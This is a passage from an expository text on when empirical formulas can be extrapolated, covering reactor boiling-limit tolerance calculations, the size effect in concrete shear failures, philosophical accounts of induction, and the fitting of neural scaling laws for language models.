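To be 95 per cent confident, the analyst goes down by another 1.645 × 0.0071, or about 0.012, which is 0.15 standard deviations. The total is therefore about 1.8 standard deviations below the mean:

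1.00 − 1.8 × 0.08 = 0.856

Statisticians call this a tolerance limit. A designer who uses it may allow a heat flux of no more than 0.856 times the predicted critical value. The ratio of predicted critical heat flux to actual heat flux must then be at least 1/0.856, or 1.17, everywhere in the reactor. Where the formula predicts a critical heat flux of 2.0 megawatts per square metre, the rod may give off at most 1.71.

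The factor of 1.8 depends on the number of tests.

| Validation tests | Factor | Lower limit on measured/predicted | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.91 | 0.767 | 1.30 |
| 30 | 2.22 | 0.822 | 1.22 |
| 300 | 1.80 | 0.856 | 1.17 |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 0.868 | 1.15 |

Real correlations have similar numbers. Mitry fitted the DCHF-1 correlation for Duke Power to 1,004 measurements from 22 test sections. The ratios had a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.0942, so this calculation gives a required ratio of about 1.19.

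More tests can bring the required ratio down only to 1.15, because the rest of the margin covers the formula's own scatter. They also provide no information about conditions unlike those tested, such as a new grid. Still, this margin comes directly from the formula's measured errors, whereas the ASME fatigue factors of 2 and 20 began as a set of separate allowances.

The calculation assumes that all the errors belong to one population, but they often don't. A formula may do worse for one distribution of power along the rods than for another, or for channels next to an unheated tube. Reviewers therefore compare such groups and, if the groups differ, take the limit from the worst one. They try not to compare too many groups, because 14 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent significance level give a better than even chance of finding a difference that isn't real.

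### Permission with conditions

The NRC can accept a correlation and still restrict its use. In one review it accepted WRB-1, a Westinghouse correlation for fuel with mixing vanes, but rejected the proposed treatment of bowed fuel rods and accepted an added penalty on the limit instead. It also restricted a related design procedure to calculations of the boiling margin, which excluded calculations of excess pressure, for example.

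Extending a formula's range requires more tests. If a main steam line breaks, the pressure in a pressurized-water reactor can drop far below its normal value, and designers often use a separate correlation for that case. Westinghouse (2006) produced one such correlation, WLOP, by modifying an existing formula to fit low-pressure data from rod bundles.

Even so, some extrapolation and judgment remain, though reviewers know where. Experimenters collect nearly all the data under steady conditions, but conditions change during the accidents and disturbances that matter. Designers treat each instant of a disturbance as if it were steady. In the past this has generally underestimated the power that a bundle can stand, and applicants usually run a few transient tests to confirm that this holds for each new formula. No fixed rule sets how closely the tests must be spaced. Reviewers mostly compare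 the spacing with that of formulas they have already approved, which is a rather weak standard if the earlier spacing was too wide.

### Two warehouse roofs

A loaded beam has to resist shear, the tendency of each vertical slice to slide past the next. Shear can open diagonal cracks in concrete, and builders can place vertical steel bars called stirrups across the likely crack paths. In thick foundation slabs, they have traditionally left out the stirrups to save work and made the slab thick enough for the concrete to carry the shear alone.

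On 17 August 1955, about 370 square metres of roof fell at a warehouse of the Wilkins Air Force Depot in Ohio while carrying only its own weight. According to UNC Charlotte, the break crossed no stirrups, and the design and workmanship met the standards of the day. Somebody had noticed severe cracks two weeks before the collapse, and workers had put temporary props under the girder. In September 1956, a warehouse at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia also lost part of its roof, although its builders had used a revised design with a few stirrups.

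Engineers attributed both failures to shear combined with tension along the girders. Concrete shrinks as it hardens and contracts when it cools, and the expansion joints that should have let the girders shorten had locked. Other warehouses built to the same plans but with working joints stayed up. In later laboratory tests, beams under both bending and lengthwise tension failed the same way as the girders. Anderson (1957) admitted in *Rigid Frame Failures* that engineers did not fully understand how concrete members carry shear.

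The American Concrete Institute (ACI) responded by requiring more stirrups, and *Using Failure Case Studies to Teach Reinforced Concrete Design* (2011) traces some of its current shear rules to these two collapses. In 1962 a joint committee of the ACI and the American Society of Civil Engineers published a new formula, which went into the 1963 code. In pounds and inches, the shear that a beam can carry without stirrups is

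V_c = (1.9√f + 2500ρ·Vd/M) × b × d

where f is the compressive strength of the concrete, b is the width of the beam and d is its effective depth, measured from the top to the middle of the steel bars near the bottom. V and M are the shear force and bending moment from the load, and ρ is the area of the steel divided by b × d. Designers often replaced the whole bracket with 2√f.

The bracket is a stress, and it stays the same if we enlarge the beam, its steel and its span in proportion. Under this formula, a slab twice as thick can always carry twice the shear. Dimensional analysis would give the same result if strength were the only property of concrete that mattered. The failure stress can depend on depth only if some other length stays fixed while the beam grows. The size of the stones in the concrete is one such length, because builders don't use bigger stones in thicker slabs.

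Collins, Quach and Bentz (2020), in *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs*, report that the beams tested for the new formula had an average effective depth of 340 mm. The warehouses had revealed that lengthwise tension was a missing variable, but these beams were too small to reveal that depth was another. Large beams are expensive to build and break, so tests of them are still rare. In a recent database of shear tests, only 4 per cent of the specimens had an effective depth of more than a metre.

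### Testing deeper beams

Kani's *How Safe are Our Large Reinforced Concrete Beams?* (1967) raised the question of size four years after the code adopted the formula. Collins and colleagues cite Kani's work among the evidence that the shear stress at failure falls as depth increases. *Shear Strength of Large Beams* (1972), however, reported tests on 15 beams from 150 to 1,000 mm deep, built as true scale models, and found that size had little effect when the modeling was correct. It added that designers might not always be able to build such beams. A true scale model of a concrete beam would need smaller stones as well as smaller dimensions, so the result doesn't contradict a size effect in beams that all contain ordinary gravel.

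In the 1980s, Shioya and colleagues tested beams up to 3 metres deep in Japan. Their largest beam carried a uniform load, and many of its steel bars stopped short of the ends, so it was not directly comparable with most laboratory beams. Collins and Kuchma (1999) warned in *How Safe Are Our Large, Lightly Reinforced Concrete Beams, Slabs, and Footings?* that the ACI's procedures could be very unsafe for such members.

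Collins and colleagues then built a 48-tonne strip of slab, 4 metres deep and 250 mm wide, with 19 metres between its supports. They left the stirrups out on one side of the loading point and put in about the minimum on the other. The side without stirrups failed at an applied load of 685 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 70 tonnes. The formula in the 2014 code, essentially the one from 1963, predicted 2,615 kilonewtons.

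Seven of the ordinary-strength concrete strips that the Toronto laboratory tested without stirrups show how the error grows. The ratios are based on the total shear force, including the part due to the strip's own weight.

| Effective depth (mm) | Measured strength divided by 2014 ACI prediction |
|---|---|
| 110 | 1.20 |
| 225 | 1.07 |
| 450 | 0.97 |
| 925 | 0.68 |
| 1,400 | 0.61 |
| 1,890 | 0.47 |
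| 3,840 | 0.38 |

Someone with only the first three results could easily mistake the decline for scatter. The formula is about right for beams close in depth to those it is based on, and conservative for shallower ones.

The deep strip also gave very little warning. Its deflection at failure was about a two-thousandth of the span, too small for anyone standing on a foundation to notice. The team repaired the broken side and loaded the strip again, and the side with stirrups failed at 2,161 kilonewtons. Part of the improvement came from its shorter span, but Collins and colleagues conclude from the whole series that even minimum stirrups suppress the size effect.

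### The prediction contests

Before the test, the Toronto group invited engineers to predict the result. Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues report in *Prediction of Shear Failure of Large Beam Based on Fracture Mechanics* that the 66 entries ranged from 250 to 3,773 kilonewtons. Half were between 1.5 and 5.5 times too high. For bending, by comparison, the major national codes give almost identical strengths.

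Cervenka and colleagues were the overall winners, with a computer simulation that predicted 745 kilonewtons, 9 per cent above the measured load. They reported that the predicted strength ranged from 603 to 906 kilonewtons when they later changed the size and type of the elements into which the program divides the concrete, and from 544 to 907 when they let the concrete's properties vary randomly from place to place.

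The University of California, Berkeley, held a similar contest in 2021 for a beam 3.56 metres deep, and the best of the 59 entries came within 2.7 per cent of the test result. In *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test*, Xu, Dönmez and colleagues (2023) call such contests essentially a lottery. The organizers gave entrants the concrete's specified compressive strength but not its tensile strength or the energy needed to crack it. From the scatter in earlier tests, Xu and colleagues estimate that a prediction based on so little information had about a 0.9 per cent chance of coming that close. If each of the 59 entries had that chance independently, the probability that at least one would come that close was about 41 per cent.

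They also showed how much the missing information matters by simulating the Berkeley beam with three sets of concrete properties, all of which matched the measured compressive strength. The simulated beams failed at 511, 673 and 884 kilonewtons, against a measured value of about 494. A single success in such a contest is therefore weak evidence for the winner's theory. The same applies to the Canadian code, whose formula gave 675 kilonewtons for the Toronto strip, only 1 per cent off. The formula's fairly accurate results over the whole Toronto series, from 110 mm to nearly 4 metres, are better evidence for it.

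### Two mechanisms and one correction

The researchers who wanted a correction for depth disagreed about the mechanism. Michael Collins and Frank Vecchio at Toronto emphasized aggregate interlock. Stones in the concrete roughen the two faces of a crack, so the faces can press against each other and resist sliding, but less as the crack widens. Cracks in a deep beam are farther apart, so each has to open wider. In the Toronto tests, the largest spacing at mid-depth was 210 mm in a strip 300 mm deep and 2,610 mm in the strip 4 metres deep. By the Toronto formula, a crack in this concrete can carry about 2.5 megapascals when 0.2 mm wide but only 0.4 when 3.3 mm wide. The deep strip had to carry 0.4 megapascals where the failure began, and just after the peak load the team measured cracks up to 4.5 mm wide there. According to the University of Toronto's *Shear brilliance*, the theory already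 implied in 1986 that the size effect should be substantial in thick slabs.

Zdeněk Bažant of Northwestern University, who co-wrote the paper on the Berkeley contest, explained the effect in terms of energy. As a crack advances, the concrete beside it relaxes and releases elastic energy. For beams of the same shape under the same stress, the energy released per square metre of new crack grows in proportion to the depth. The energy needed to open that square metre is a property of the concrete and does not depend on the depth. A deeper beam therefore cracks through at a lower stress, which for very large beams is inversely proportional to the square root of the depth.

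This theory also includes a length, which the old formula lacked. The length equals the concrete's stiffness times its fracture energy, divided by the square of its tensile strength. It is about 0.3 metres with the values that Cervenka and colleagues assumed for the Toronto concrete. Most of the older tests used beams about that deep, while the big strip was 13 times as deep.

The two accounts are less opposed than their supporters' dispute might suggest. The winning Toronto simulation used fracture mechanics, although Xu and colleagues write that neither contest winner did. It used fracture energy to calculate how the cracks opened, and the Toronto interlock formula to limit how much shear they could carry. The accounts do differ at extreme depths, where the Toronto formula eventually makes the failure stress fall in inverse proportion to the depth rather than to its square root. Yu, Le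 and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Main Models for Size Effect on Shear Strength*, compared the competing formulas for the ACI's committee on shear. Xu and colleagues later described the remaining disagreements between Europe, Japan and the United States as persistent but narrow.

The ACI did not have to wait for a winner. In its 2019 code, it multiplied the shear strength of members without minimum stirrups by a size factor,

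λ = √(2 / (1 + d/10)), but never more than 1

with d in inches. This has the form of Bažant's law. The factor is 1 at a depth of 10 inches and 0.63 at 40 inches. The Toronto strip had an effective depth of 151.2 inches, so

λ = √(2 / 16.12) = 0.35

For such thick slabs, doubling the depth now adds only about 40 per cent to the calculated strength.

The Toronto group also cast a smaller strip from some of the same concrete, which lets us check the factor. Its effective depth was 10.4 inches, for which λ is 0.99, so the deep strip should fail at about 36 per cent of the smaller strip's failure stress. The deep strip failed at 0.365 megapascals and the smaller one at 1.03, a ratio of 35 per cent. This was not a blind prediction, because the contest results were published in 2015. The 2019 code also lowers the calculated strength of lightly reinforced members, and the full calculation gives 394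 kilonewtons for the deep strip, 42 per cent below the load it carried. Collins and colleagues call this safe, if very conservative.

### What a stated boundary would have changed

The ACI added beam size to its formula 52 years after Kani's article. Margins elsewhere in the code probably helped the old version last. Xu and colleagues explain that the ACI had set the formula near the bottom of the scattered test results, about 65 per cent below the average. They estimate that beams designed under the old rules would fail at between 1.3 and 8 times the design load. Most beams had so much spare strength that designers had little chance of learning from experience that a few large, lightly reinforced ones had hardly any.

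A tolerance limit would not have solved this. If the 1962 committee had calculated one from its small beams, with 95 per cent probability and 95 per cent confidence, the limit would have looked rigorous but still been wrong for a 4-metre slab. The method works for reactor fuel because the tests include the variables that matter and use a bundle very like the one the reactor will contain. Engineers test with the actual grid when they don't know exactly how it affects boiling.

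A stated maximum depth would have helped much more. If the 1963 code had restricted the formula to beams no deeper than those tested, the designer of a thicker slab would have had to add stirrups or pay for a test. Building officials can refuse a design, but they had no obvious reason to refuse one that followed the code. Some engineers allowed for the size effect before the code required it, including the designers of the Wilshire Grand Center, a 73-story tower in Los Angeles with a foundation 5.4 metres thick.

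Building codes could not copy the whole NRC procedure. A few companies make reactor fuel, and each can test its own design, while the ACI's code has to cover every concrete that a builder might mix. As Xu and colleagues point out, the code can't require designers to know the fracture energy. For an unusually large project, however, a builder can test the design much as the fuel companies do. The Berkeley beam represented a slice of the thick foundation slabs that a contractor was planning to build, with the same concrete and reinforcement, and the contractor learned from the test how much shear those slabs could carry.

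## Arguments about extrapolating without a mechanism

Stating the range over which a formula was tested keeps designers from using it outside that range. But eventually a project will need a slab thicker than any tested, and someone must then either pay for a new test or decide that the formula still holds. The old measurements alone aren't enough to decide whether it does, because infinitely many curves fit them but differ elsewhere.

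It is easy to construct such curves. Johannes Kepler found that a planet's period T, in years, is R^(3/2), where R is its distance from the Sun in astronomical units (the Earth's distance is 1). He knew six planets, from Mercury to Saturn. Now add another term:

T = R^(3/2) + c(R − R₁)(R − R₂)(R − R₃)(R − R₄)(R − R₅)(R − R₆)

where R₁ to R₆ are the distances of the six planets and c is any number at all. At each planet one of the brackets is zero, so the new formula agrees exactly with Kepler's law. At 7 units, between Jupiter and Saturn, Kepler's law gives a period of 18.5 years, but the new formula gives 12.3 if c is 0.001 and 24.8 if c is −0.001. At 19.2 units, where William Herschel found Uranus in 1781, Kepler's law gives the right answer, 84 years. With c at 0.001, the rival formula gives more than 15,000.

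### Grue and the bent power law

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its best-known form. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. People with this same evidence would expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green if they generalize from "green", but blue if they generalize from "grue".

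Measurements that fit a power law also fit other laws that differ from it only outside the measured range. Suppose that measurements up to x = 100 fit y = √x. They fit equally well a law in which y = √x up to x = 100 and y = 10 × (x/100)^(1/4) beyond it. At x = 10,000, the first law gives y = 100 and the second gives y = 31.6.

A rule to prefer the simpler formula works only after someone has chosen the right variable, which takes knowledge of the subject. The bent law looks more complicated because it has an arbitrary break in the middle, but Goodman argued that this depends on the vocabulary. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". The same applies to the formulas. Let u equal x up to 100 and 10√x beyond. The bent law is then y = √u, while the original law changes from √u to u/10 at u = 100.

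Nobody seriously expects blue emeralds, but measurements do bend away from fitted curves, as they did for pipe friction and deep concrete beams.

### What Akaike's criterion estimates

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a well-founded way to weigh simplicity against fit. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used it in 1994 to explain why scientists are right to prefer simpler curves.

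An analyst who gives a formula more adjustable constants can always make it fit the existing data at least as well. Part of the improvement comes from following the random errors, which will be different next time. Akaike measured fit by the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the fitted formula gives to the data. He proved that, under certain conditions, this overstates the expected fit to new data by an average of one unit for each adjustable constant. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this:

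AIC = 2 × (number of constants) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

The analyst chooses the formula with the lowest value. If the random errors follow a normal distribution of known width, we can replace the last term with the sum of the squared misses, each measured in standard deviations. Suppose that sum is 19 for a straight line with two constants and 16 for a cubic with four. The value is then 23 for the line and 24 for the cubic, so the analyst chooses the line although the cubic fits better. This argument doesn't assume that nature is simple, and the analyst would have chosen the cubic if its sum had been 12.

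The "new data" in Akaike's theorem must come from a repetition of the same experiment. Forster, in *Predictive Accuracy as an Achievable Goal of Science*, accepted that the theorem explains only what he called interpolative accuracy, and counted it a merit of the approach that it makes clear what remains to be explained. Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, illustrated this limit with 100 noisy points generated between x = −1 and 1 from a bell-shaped curve, 10 times e^(−x²). They fitted a constant plus sines and cosines, and five terms gave a good fit. But these sines and cosines repeat every 2 units, so at x = 2 the fitted curve returns to about 10, while the true curve has fallen to 0.18.

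Even calling a fitted formula "interpolative" overstates its reliability, because it may predict poorly between the data points. Myrvold and Harper also fitted the six planets with a quartic, a polynomial with five constants, which came closer to the observed values than Kepler's law. An astronomer who only wanted to predict further measurements of the same six planets should prefer the quartic, but it would give poor predictions for a body orbiting between two of them.

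Moll, Steel and Montgomery argue in *AIC and the challenge of complexity* that scientists who study complex systems often want to predict a future in which conditions have changed, and that Akaike's assumption will then usually fail. Their example is the return of wolves to Yellowstone National Park.

The obvious remedy is to fit a formula in one range and test it in another. Busemeyer and Wang did this with simulated choices between gambles in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* (2000). They fitted three formulas to choices for 17 gambles with small or medium payoffs, then used the same constants to predict choices for 12 gambles with large payoffs. Only one formula accounted for how widely the payoffs varied. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

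| Formula | AIC in the fitted range | Misfit for large payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| One constant, spread of payoffs ignored | 841 | 6,420 |
| Six constants, spread ignored | 45 | 74,216 |
| Two constants, spread included | 177 | 272 |

The formula with the best AIC score then did worst. More data would not have helped, since the penalty for extra constants matters less as the sample grows. Busemeyer and Wang had generated the choices from a model that included the spread, so they knew in advance which formula had the right principle. Their result proves that AIC can lead to a bad choice of formula for extrapolation, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

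### Why Kepler's law could be extended

The philosopher Howard Stein asked Harper what evidence Newton had against a force that obeys the inverse-square law at the distances each planet covers but departs wildly from it at the distances in between. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) can't reject such a force, because repeated measurements of the same planets would never reveal the departure.

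Myrvold and Harper answer that Newton treated the exponent as a property of a single field of acceleration around the Sun, and measured it in more than one way. Comparing the planets with one another gives an exponent of −2, by way of Kepler's law. Each orbit also gives a value by itself. If the force varies as distance to the power γ, and the long axis of a nearly circular orbit turns by p degrees in each revolution, then

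γ = (360/(360 + p))² − 3

An axis that doesn't turn gives exactly −2. One that turned by one degree per revolution would give −2.0055, so the test is very sensitive.

The planets' orbits also give nearly the same value for the strength of the field. Myrvold and Harper used each orbit to calculate the acceleration a body would have at 7 astronomical units, where there was no planet. The six answers lie between 0.8055 and 0.8120 astronomical units per year squared, a spread of less than 1 per cent. Someone who believes in a wild force has to treat this agreement as luck. The coefficients of the quartic measure nothing outside the fit, so they can't be checked in this way. The Princeton group made a similar check for pipes by testing whether every part of their data gave the same value of κ.

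Agreement of this kind is a good reason to extrapolate, but it isn't a guarantee. The long axis of Mercury's orbit turns slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, by 43 seconds of arc per century, and physicists needed general relativity to explain the difference.

### Norton on local facts

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all do. Chemists rely on the first, but the second is plainly weak, so the form can't be what makes an inference good.

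Norton argues that adding a condition, such as that the things in question must be uniform, doesn't help, because nobody can say what "uniform" means here without mentioning particular facts about bismuth and wax. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" refers to various mixtures of hydrocarbons. He concludes that facts of this kind justify inductions, each only in its own domain. Even the fact about elements has exceptions, since sulfur has several forms with different melting points. The same argument rules out grue, because what we know about the color of minerals supports "green" and not a change on a certain date.

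Engineers can justify extending the logarithmic law in pipes because viscosity stops affecting the main flow at high Reynolds numbers, which experimenters can investigate separately from the friction curve.

The usual worry about Norton's theory is that it leads to a regress. Chemists learned the fact about elements by generalizing from samples, so that generalization needs another fact to license it, and so on. Norton thinks this is much less damaging than the corresponding problem for universal rules, which would have to justify themselves, because each step leads only to another ordinary fact that scientists can examine. That seems right for bismuth, but it is less reassuring for someone who has a good curve and doesn't know any relevant fact, since on Norton's theory that person has no license to extrapolate.

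*The Facts of the Matter*, a sympathetic critique, argues that facts alone can't settle the main disputes about induction, because those disputes are about its proper standards and aims. For instance, reactor regulators had to choose how much confidence to require, which facts about boiling water couldn't settle for them.

### Woodward on invariance

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argued that people can use a relation to control things only if it keeps holding when somebody deliberately changes one of its variables. A barometer reading predicts storms, but moving the needle doesn't start one. The relation between the force on a spring and its stretch does hold under such changes, so doubling the force doubles the stretch.

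This rule holds for the spring only until the metal yields. Woodward thinks that this doesn't undermine the rule below that point. A relation can be invariant under some changes and not others, so it can guide a design and even explain something without being exceptionless or following from a deeper law. Cartwright's phenomenological laws fit this account easily.

Woodward's account is probably the most accurate description of what an engineering correlation is, but it gives much less help with extrapolation. Someone who has pulled a spring with forces up to 10 newtons knows that the rule relating force to extension is invariant up to 10 newtons. Asking whether it is invariant at 20 only restates the question of whether the rule can be extrapolated. The account does warn against expecting a relation found by watching a system to hold when someone takes control of it.

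### Steel and the extrapolator's circle

Biologists often extrapolate from one kind of system to another, as when they test a chemical on rats to learn whether it harms people. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Daniel Steel, who also worked on the Yellowstone paper, described a circle in this reasoning:

1. Rats differ from people in many ways, so a result in rats is evidence about people only if the two are alike in the respects that matter.
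2. To know that they are alike in those respects, a toxicologist has to know how the chemical acts in people.
3. A toxicologist who already knew that would not need the rats.

Steel replies that the toxicologist doesn't need to know everything in step 2. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mold that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly affects mice. The liver first turns aflatoxin into a reactive compound, which an enzyme may then neutralize before it damages DNA. The first stage is much the same in rats, mice and people, but mice have a far more effective enzyme at the second stage, and people resemble rats in this respect. A toxicologist who has traced the process in animals therefore has to compare only the stages where the species are likely to differ. Comparing a late stage, such as the damage to DNA, is even better, because any important earlier difference should affect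 it.

The method works only if the mechanism in the animal is known. It is also better at showing that an effect occurs than how large it is, and engineers nearly always need to know the size. Toxicologists can also examine human tissue, but engineers can't examine the thick slab because it hasn't been built yet.

Engineers have a way around the extrapolator's circle that biologists mostly lack. A naval architect can calculate a ship's Reynolds number from the drawings, without knowing its resistance, and so can check whether a model is similar to the ship before anyone builds it. The check can fail if the list of variables behind it omits one that matters, as Froude's predecessors learned.

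In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott suggests that many difficulties in research on language models are also questions about the limits of extrapolation.

### Batterman on details that don't matter

Tracing a mechanism would be unnecessary if its details made no difference. Robert Batterman argued in *The Devil in the Details* (2002) that the details sometimes don't matter, and that physicists can show why.

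When a liquid heats up in a sealed vessel, its density falls and that of the vapor above it rises, until the two become equal at a critical temperature T_c. Just below that temperature the difference between them varies as

(1 − T/T_c)^β

with β at about 0.33. Fluids made of quite different molecules share this exponent, and so do some magnets, if we replace the difference in density by the strength of the magnetization. Physicists call such agreement universality.

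Physicists use a method called the renormalization group to explain why very different fluids share the same exponent. They replace each small block of molecules with one averaged unit, work out the forces between these units, then group the units into bigger blocks and repeat. Most features that distinguish one fluid from another get weaker at each step. A feature that halves each time has less than a thousandth of its strength left after ten steps. The fluids therefore end up with the same large-scale description, which determines the exponent.

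If the details of a fluid become irrelevant in this way, a physicist can predict β for an untested fluid while knowing almost nothing about its molecules. An engineer with a power law would benefit from the same situation, because not knowing the mechanism would then be harmless.

Applying a known exponent to a new system, however, requires showing that the system belongs to the same universality class, which depends on a few features such as the number of dimensions. In an effectively two-dimensional layer, for example, β is 0.125. The method also leaves out much that a designer needs, such as the critical temperature, which differs from fluid to fluid and still has to be measured or calculated in detail. Most importantly, a straight line on logarithmic paper is not evidence of universality. Barenblatt and the Princeton group disagreed about whether viscosity stops affecting the flow in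 a wide pipe, and only new data could test that.

### Looking inside the gearbox

John Wentworth, a researcher who writes about AI and scientific method, makes a popular case for mechanisms in *Gears vs Behavior* (2019). He imagines a sealed gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams train programs on hundreds of thousands of measurements, and the best program predicts the wheel from the crank almost perfectly. The program fails when someone attaches a motor that turns the crank faster than any person could, or throws a previously untouched switch on top of the box that disconnects the gears. A person who has looked inside can still predict what the wheel will do in both cases.

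Wentworth calls a model "gears-level" if looking inside the system could prove it wrong even when all its predictions about the system's outward behavior are right. For example, a box with three gears connecting a crank to a wheel can behave identically to a box with five, so no one could tell them apart by measuring only the crank and the wheel.

His real example is the Phillips curve, an inverse relation between inflation and unemployment that held over almost a century of data. Some people inferred that governments could keep unemployment low by keeping inflation high. When central banks pursued more inflation, people came to expect it and changed their behavior, and in the 1970s many countries had both high inflation and high unemployment. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted this from models of how individuals form expectations. Woodward warns about this kind of failure, but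 Friedman and Phelps could also say in advance which change would cause it.

Wentworth concedes that a black-box fit can predict very well if data are plentiful and conditions don't change. In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019), he adds that finding the gears, or underlying mechanism, takes a lot of effort and is worthwhile only for someone who will reuse them. He describes an experiment in which groups of people moved weights along a wheel to make it roll down a ramp faster. They found settings that were good enough for a single ramp, but became hardly any better at predicting how untried settings would perform.

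He also warns against discarding knowledge because its mechanism is unknown. Indigenous South Americans processed manioc, a starchy root, by an elaborate method whose purpose they may not have been able to explain. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the method, which removes cyanide, and people who ate the root there fell ill over time. Chemists now know about the cyanide, so they can test a new recipe for it directly.

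The argument's weak point is that the gears are partly black boxes too. If the crank's gear has 40 teeth and the wheel's has 10, the wheel turns four times as fast as the crank, so a motor running at 3,000 turns a minute should drive the wheel at 12,000, as long as the teeth don't fail. To predict whether they will, a designer looks up a stress-life curve fitted to tests on other pieces of steel. Counting the teeth also leaves out heat and vibration, which hardly matter at hand speed, much as the theory Vincenti's group tested left out viscosity.

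A mechanistic model still requires extrapolation, but from the behavior of the parts rather than that of the whole machine. This is usually an improvement, because experimenters can test the parts separately and under harsher conditions than the whole machine has met. For example, they can spin one gear at 12,000 turns a minute before attaching the motor. But a model with the wrong list of parts may inspire more confidence than an empirical curve that everyone knows has no mechanism behind it.

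### Four tests before extrapolating

These philosophers disagree about what justifies an extrapolation, but an engineer can draw practical tests from their arguments. One is to ask whether the list of variables is complete. Nobody can check every quantity, and most are harmless. The dangerous ones stayed constant throughout the experiments but will differ in the new case. For example, early tests on concrete beams did not reveal the effect of depth because the beams were too small. An experimenter who suspects such a variable can deliberately change it inside the tested range and see whether the result changes.

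The engineer also has to ask whether a regime boundary lies between the data and the target. The boundary often lies where two lengths or two forces become equal, such as the height of the bumps on a pipe wall and the thickness of the viscous layer, so the engineer can estimate its location in advance. This test depends most on knowing something about the mechanism, since the curve may show no sign of the boundary, as with the drag on a smooth sphere.

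Next, the engineer can fit several plausible formulas to the same data and see how far apart their predictions are at the target. The table compares a power law with a formula that levels off, both fitted to measurements between x = 1 and x = 100.

| x | 100·x^(−0.25) | 5.4 + 94.6·x^(−0.279) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 10 | 56.2 | 55.2 | 2% |
| 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 | none |
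| 1,000 | 17.8 | 19.2 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 12.6 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 134% |

If each measurement has an error of 2 or 3 per cent, it would take many measurements to distinguish these formulas inside the fitted range. A designer who needs y at 1,000 to within 10 per cent can use either. At a million, the data are almost no guide, however well each formula fits. Because of Goodman's problem, some rival formula will always diverge, so the engineer needs facts of the kind Norton described to decide which rivals are plausible.

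Finally, an intermediate check may be possible. An engineer can hold back the measurements above x = 30, fit the rest and predict the ones held back, as Busemeyer and Wang did with the large payoffs. This requires no new measurements, but a new measurement part of the way to the target is better. If the target is 10,000, a single result at 1,000 that is accurate to 2 per cent would usually distinguish between the two formulas in the table, though it would not reveal a sudden change at 5,000.

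## How neural scaling laws are fitted and extrapolated

A single large training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the developer of a language model can't build several full-size versions and keep the best. Instead, the developer trains many small models on different amounts of text and records each one's loss on text it has not seen. The developer then chooses a formula with a few adjustable constants and fits it to these losses. The fitted formula is a neural scaling law, and the developer uses it to predict the loss of a much larger model.

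The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text. The next word can't always be predicted, so E is plausibly above zero, but its value is an extrapolation. The second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss due to limited data. Their sum is the reducible loss, the most that adding parameters and text can remove. If α is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by about a fifth and leaves the third unchanged.

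Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their fitting program compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. It used the Huber loss, which squares errors smaller than about 0.1 per cent but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few bad runs would not dominate the fit. Because the program improved its estimate step by step, it could get stuck at a mediocre answer, so they ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

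### The best size for a given budget

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute C is roughly 6ND. At a fixed budget, a bigger model has to make do with fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which for this formula means

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

The best N therefore grows as C to the power β/(α + β).

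Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as a network's width or depth had little effect on loss within a wide range. They advised developers to train very large models on fairly little text and to stop well before the loss levelled off. In their fit, the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the power at about 0.50. The table shows the results of applying each rule to a 1,000-fold increase in compute.

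| Rule | Parameters multiplied by | Tokens multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, C^0.73 | 155 | 6.5 |
| Hoffmann, C^0.50 | 32 | 32 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on four times as much text. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

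Most of the disagreement came from choices that affect small models more than large ones. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attributed much of it to Kaplan and colleagues' decision to leave the embeddings out of their parameter counts. The embeddings are a table that gives each token in the vocabulary its own list of numbers. A small model with 8 layers, 512 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 25 million parameters in its layers and another 26 million in the table. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token has 64 billion parameters in its layers and only 0.4 billion in the table. The second model is about 1,300 times as large as the first if the table is counted, and about 2,600 times as large if it isn't. A fit to small models that ignores the table therefore overestimates how fast the best size grows.

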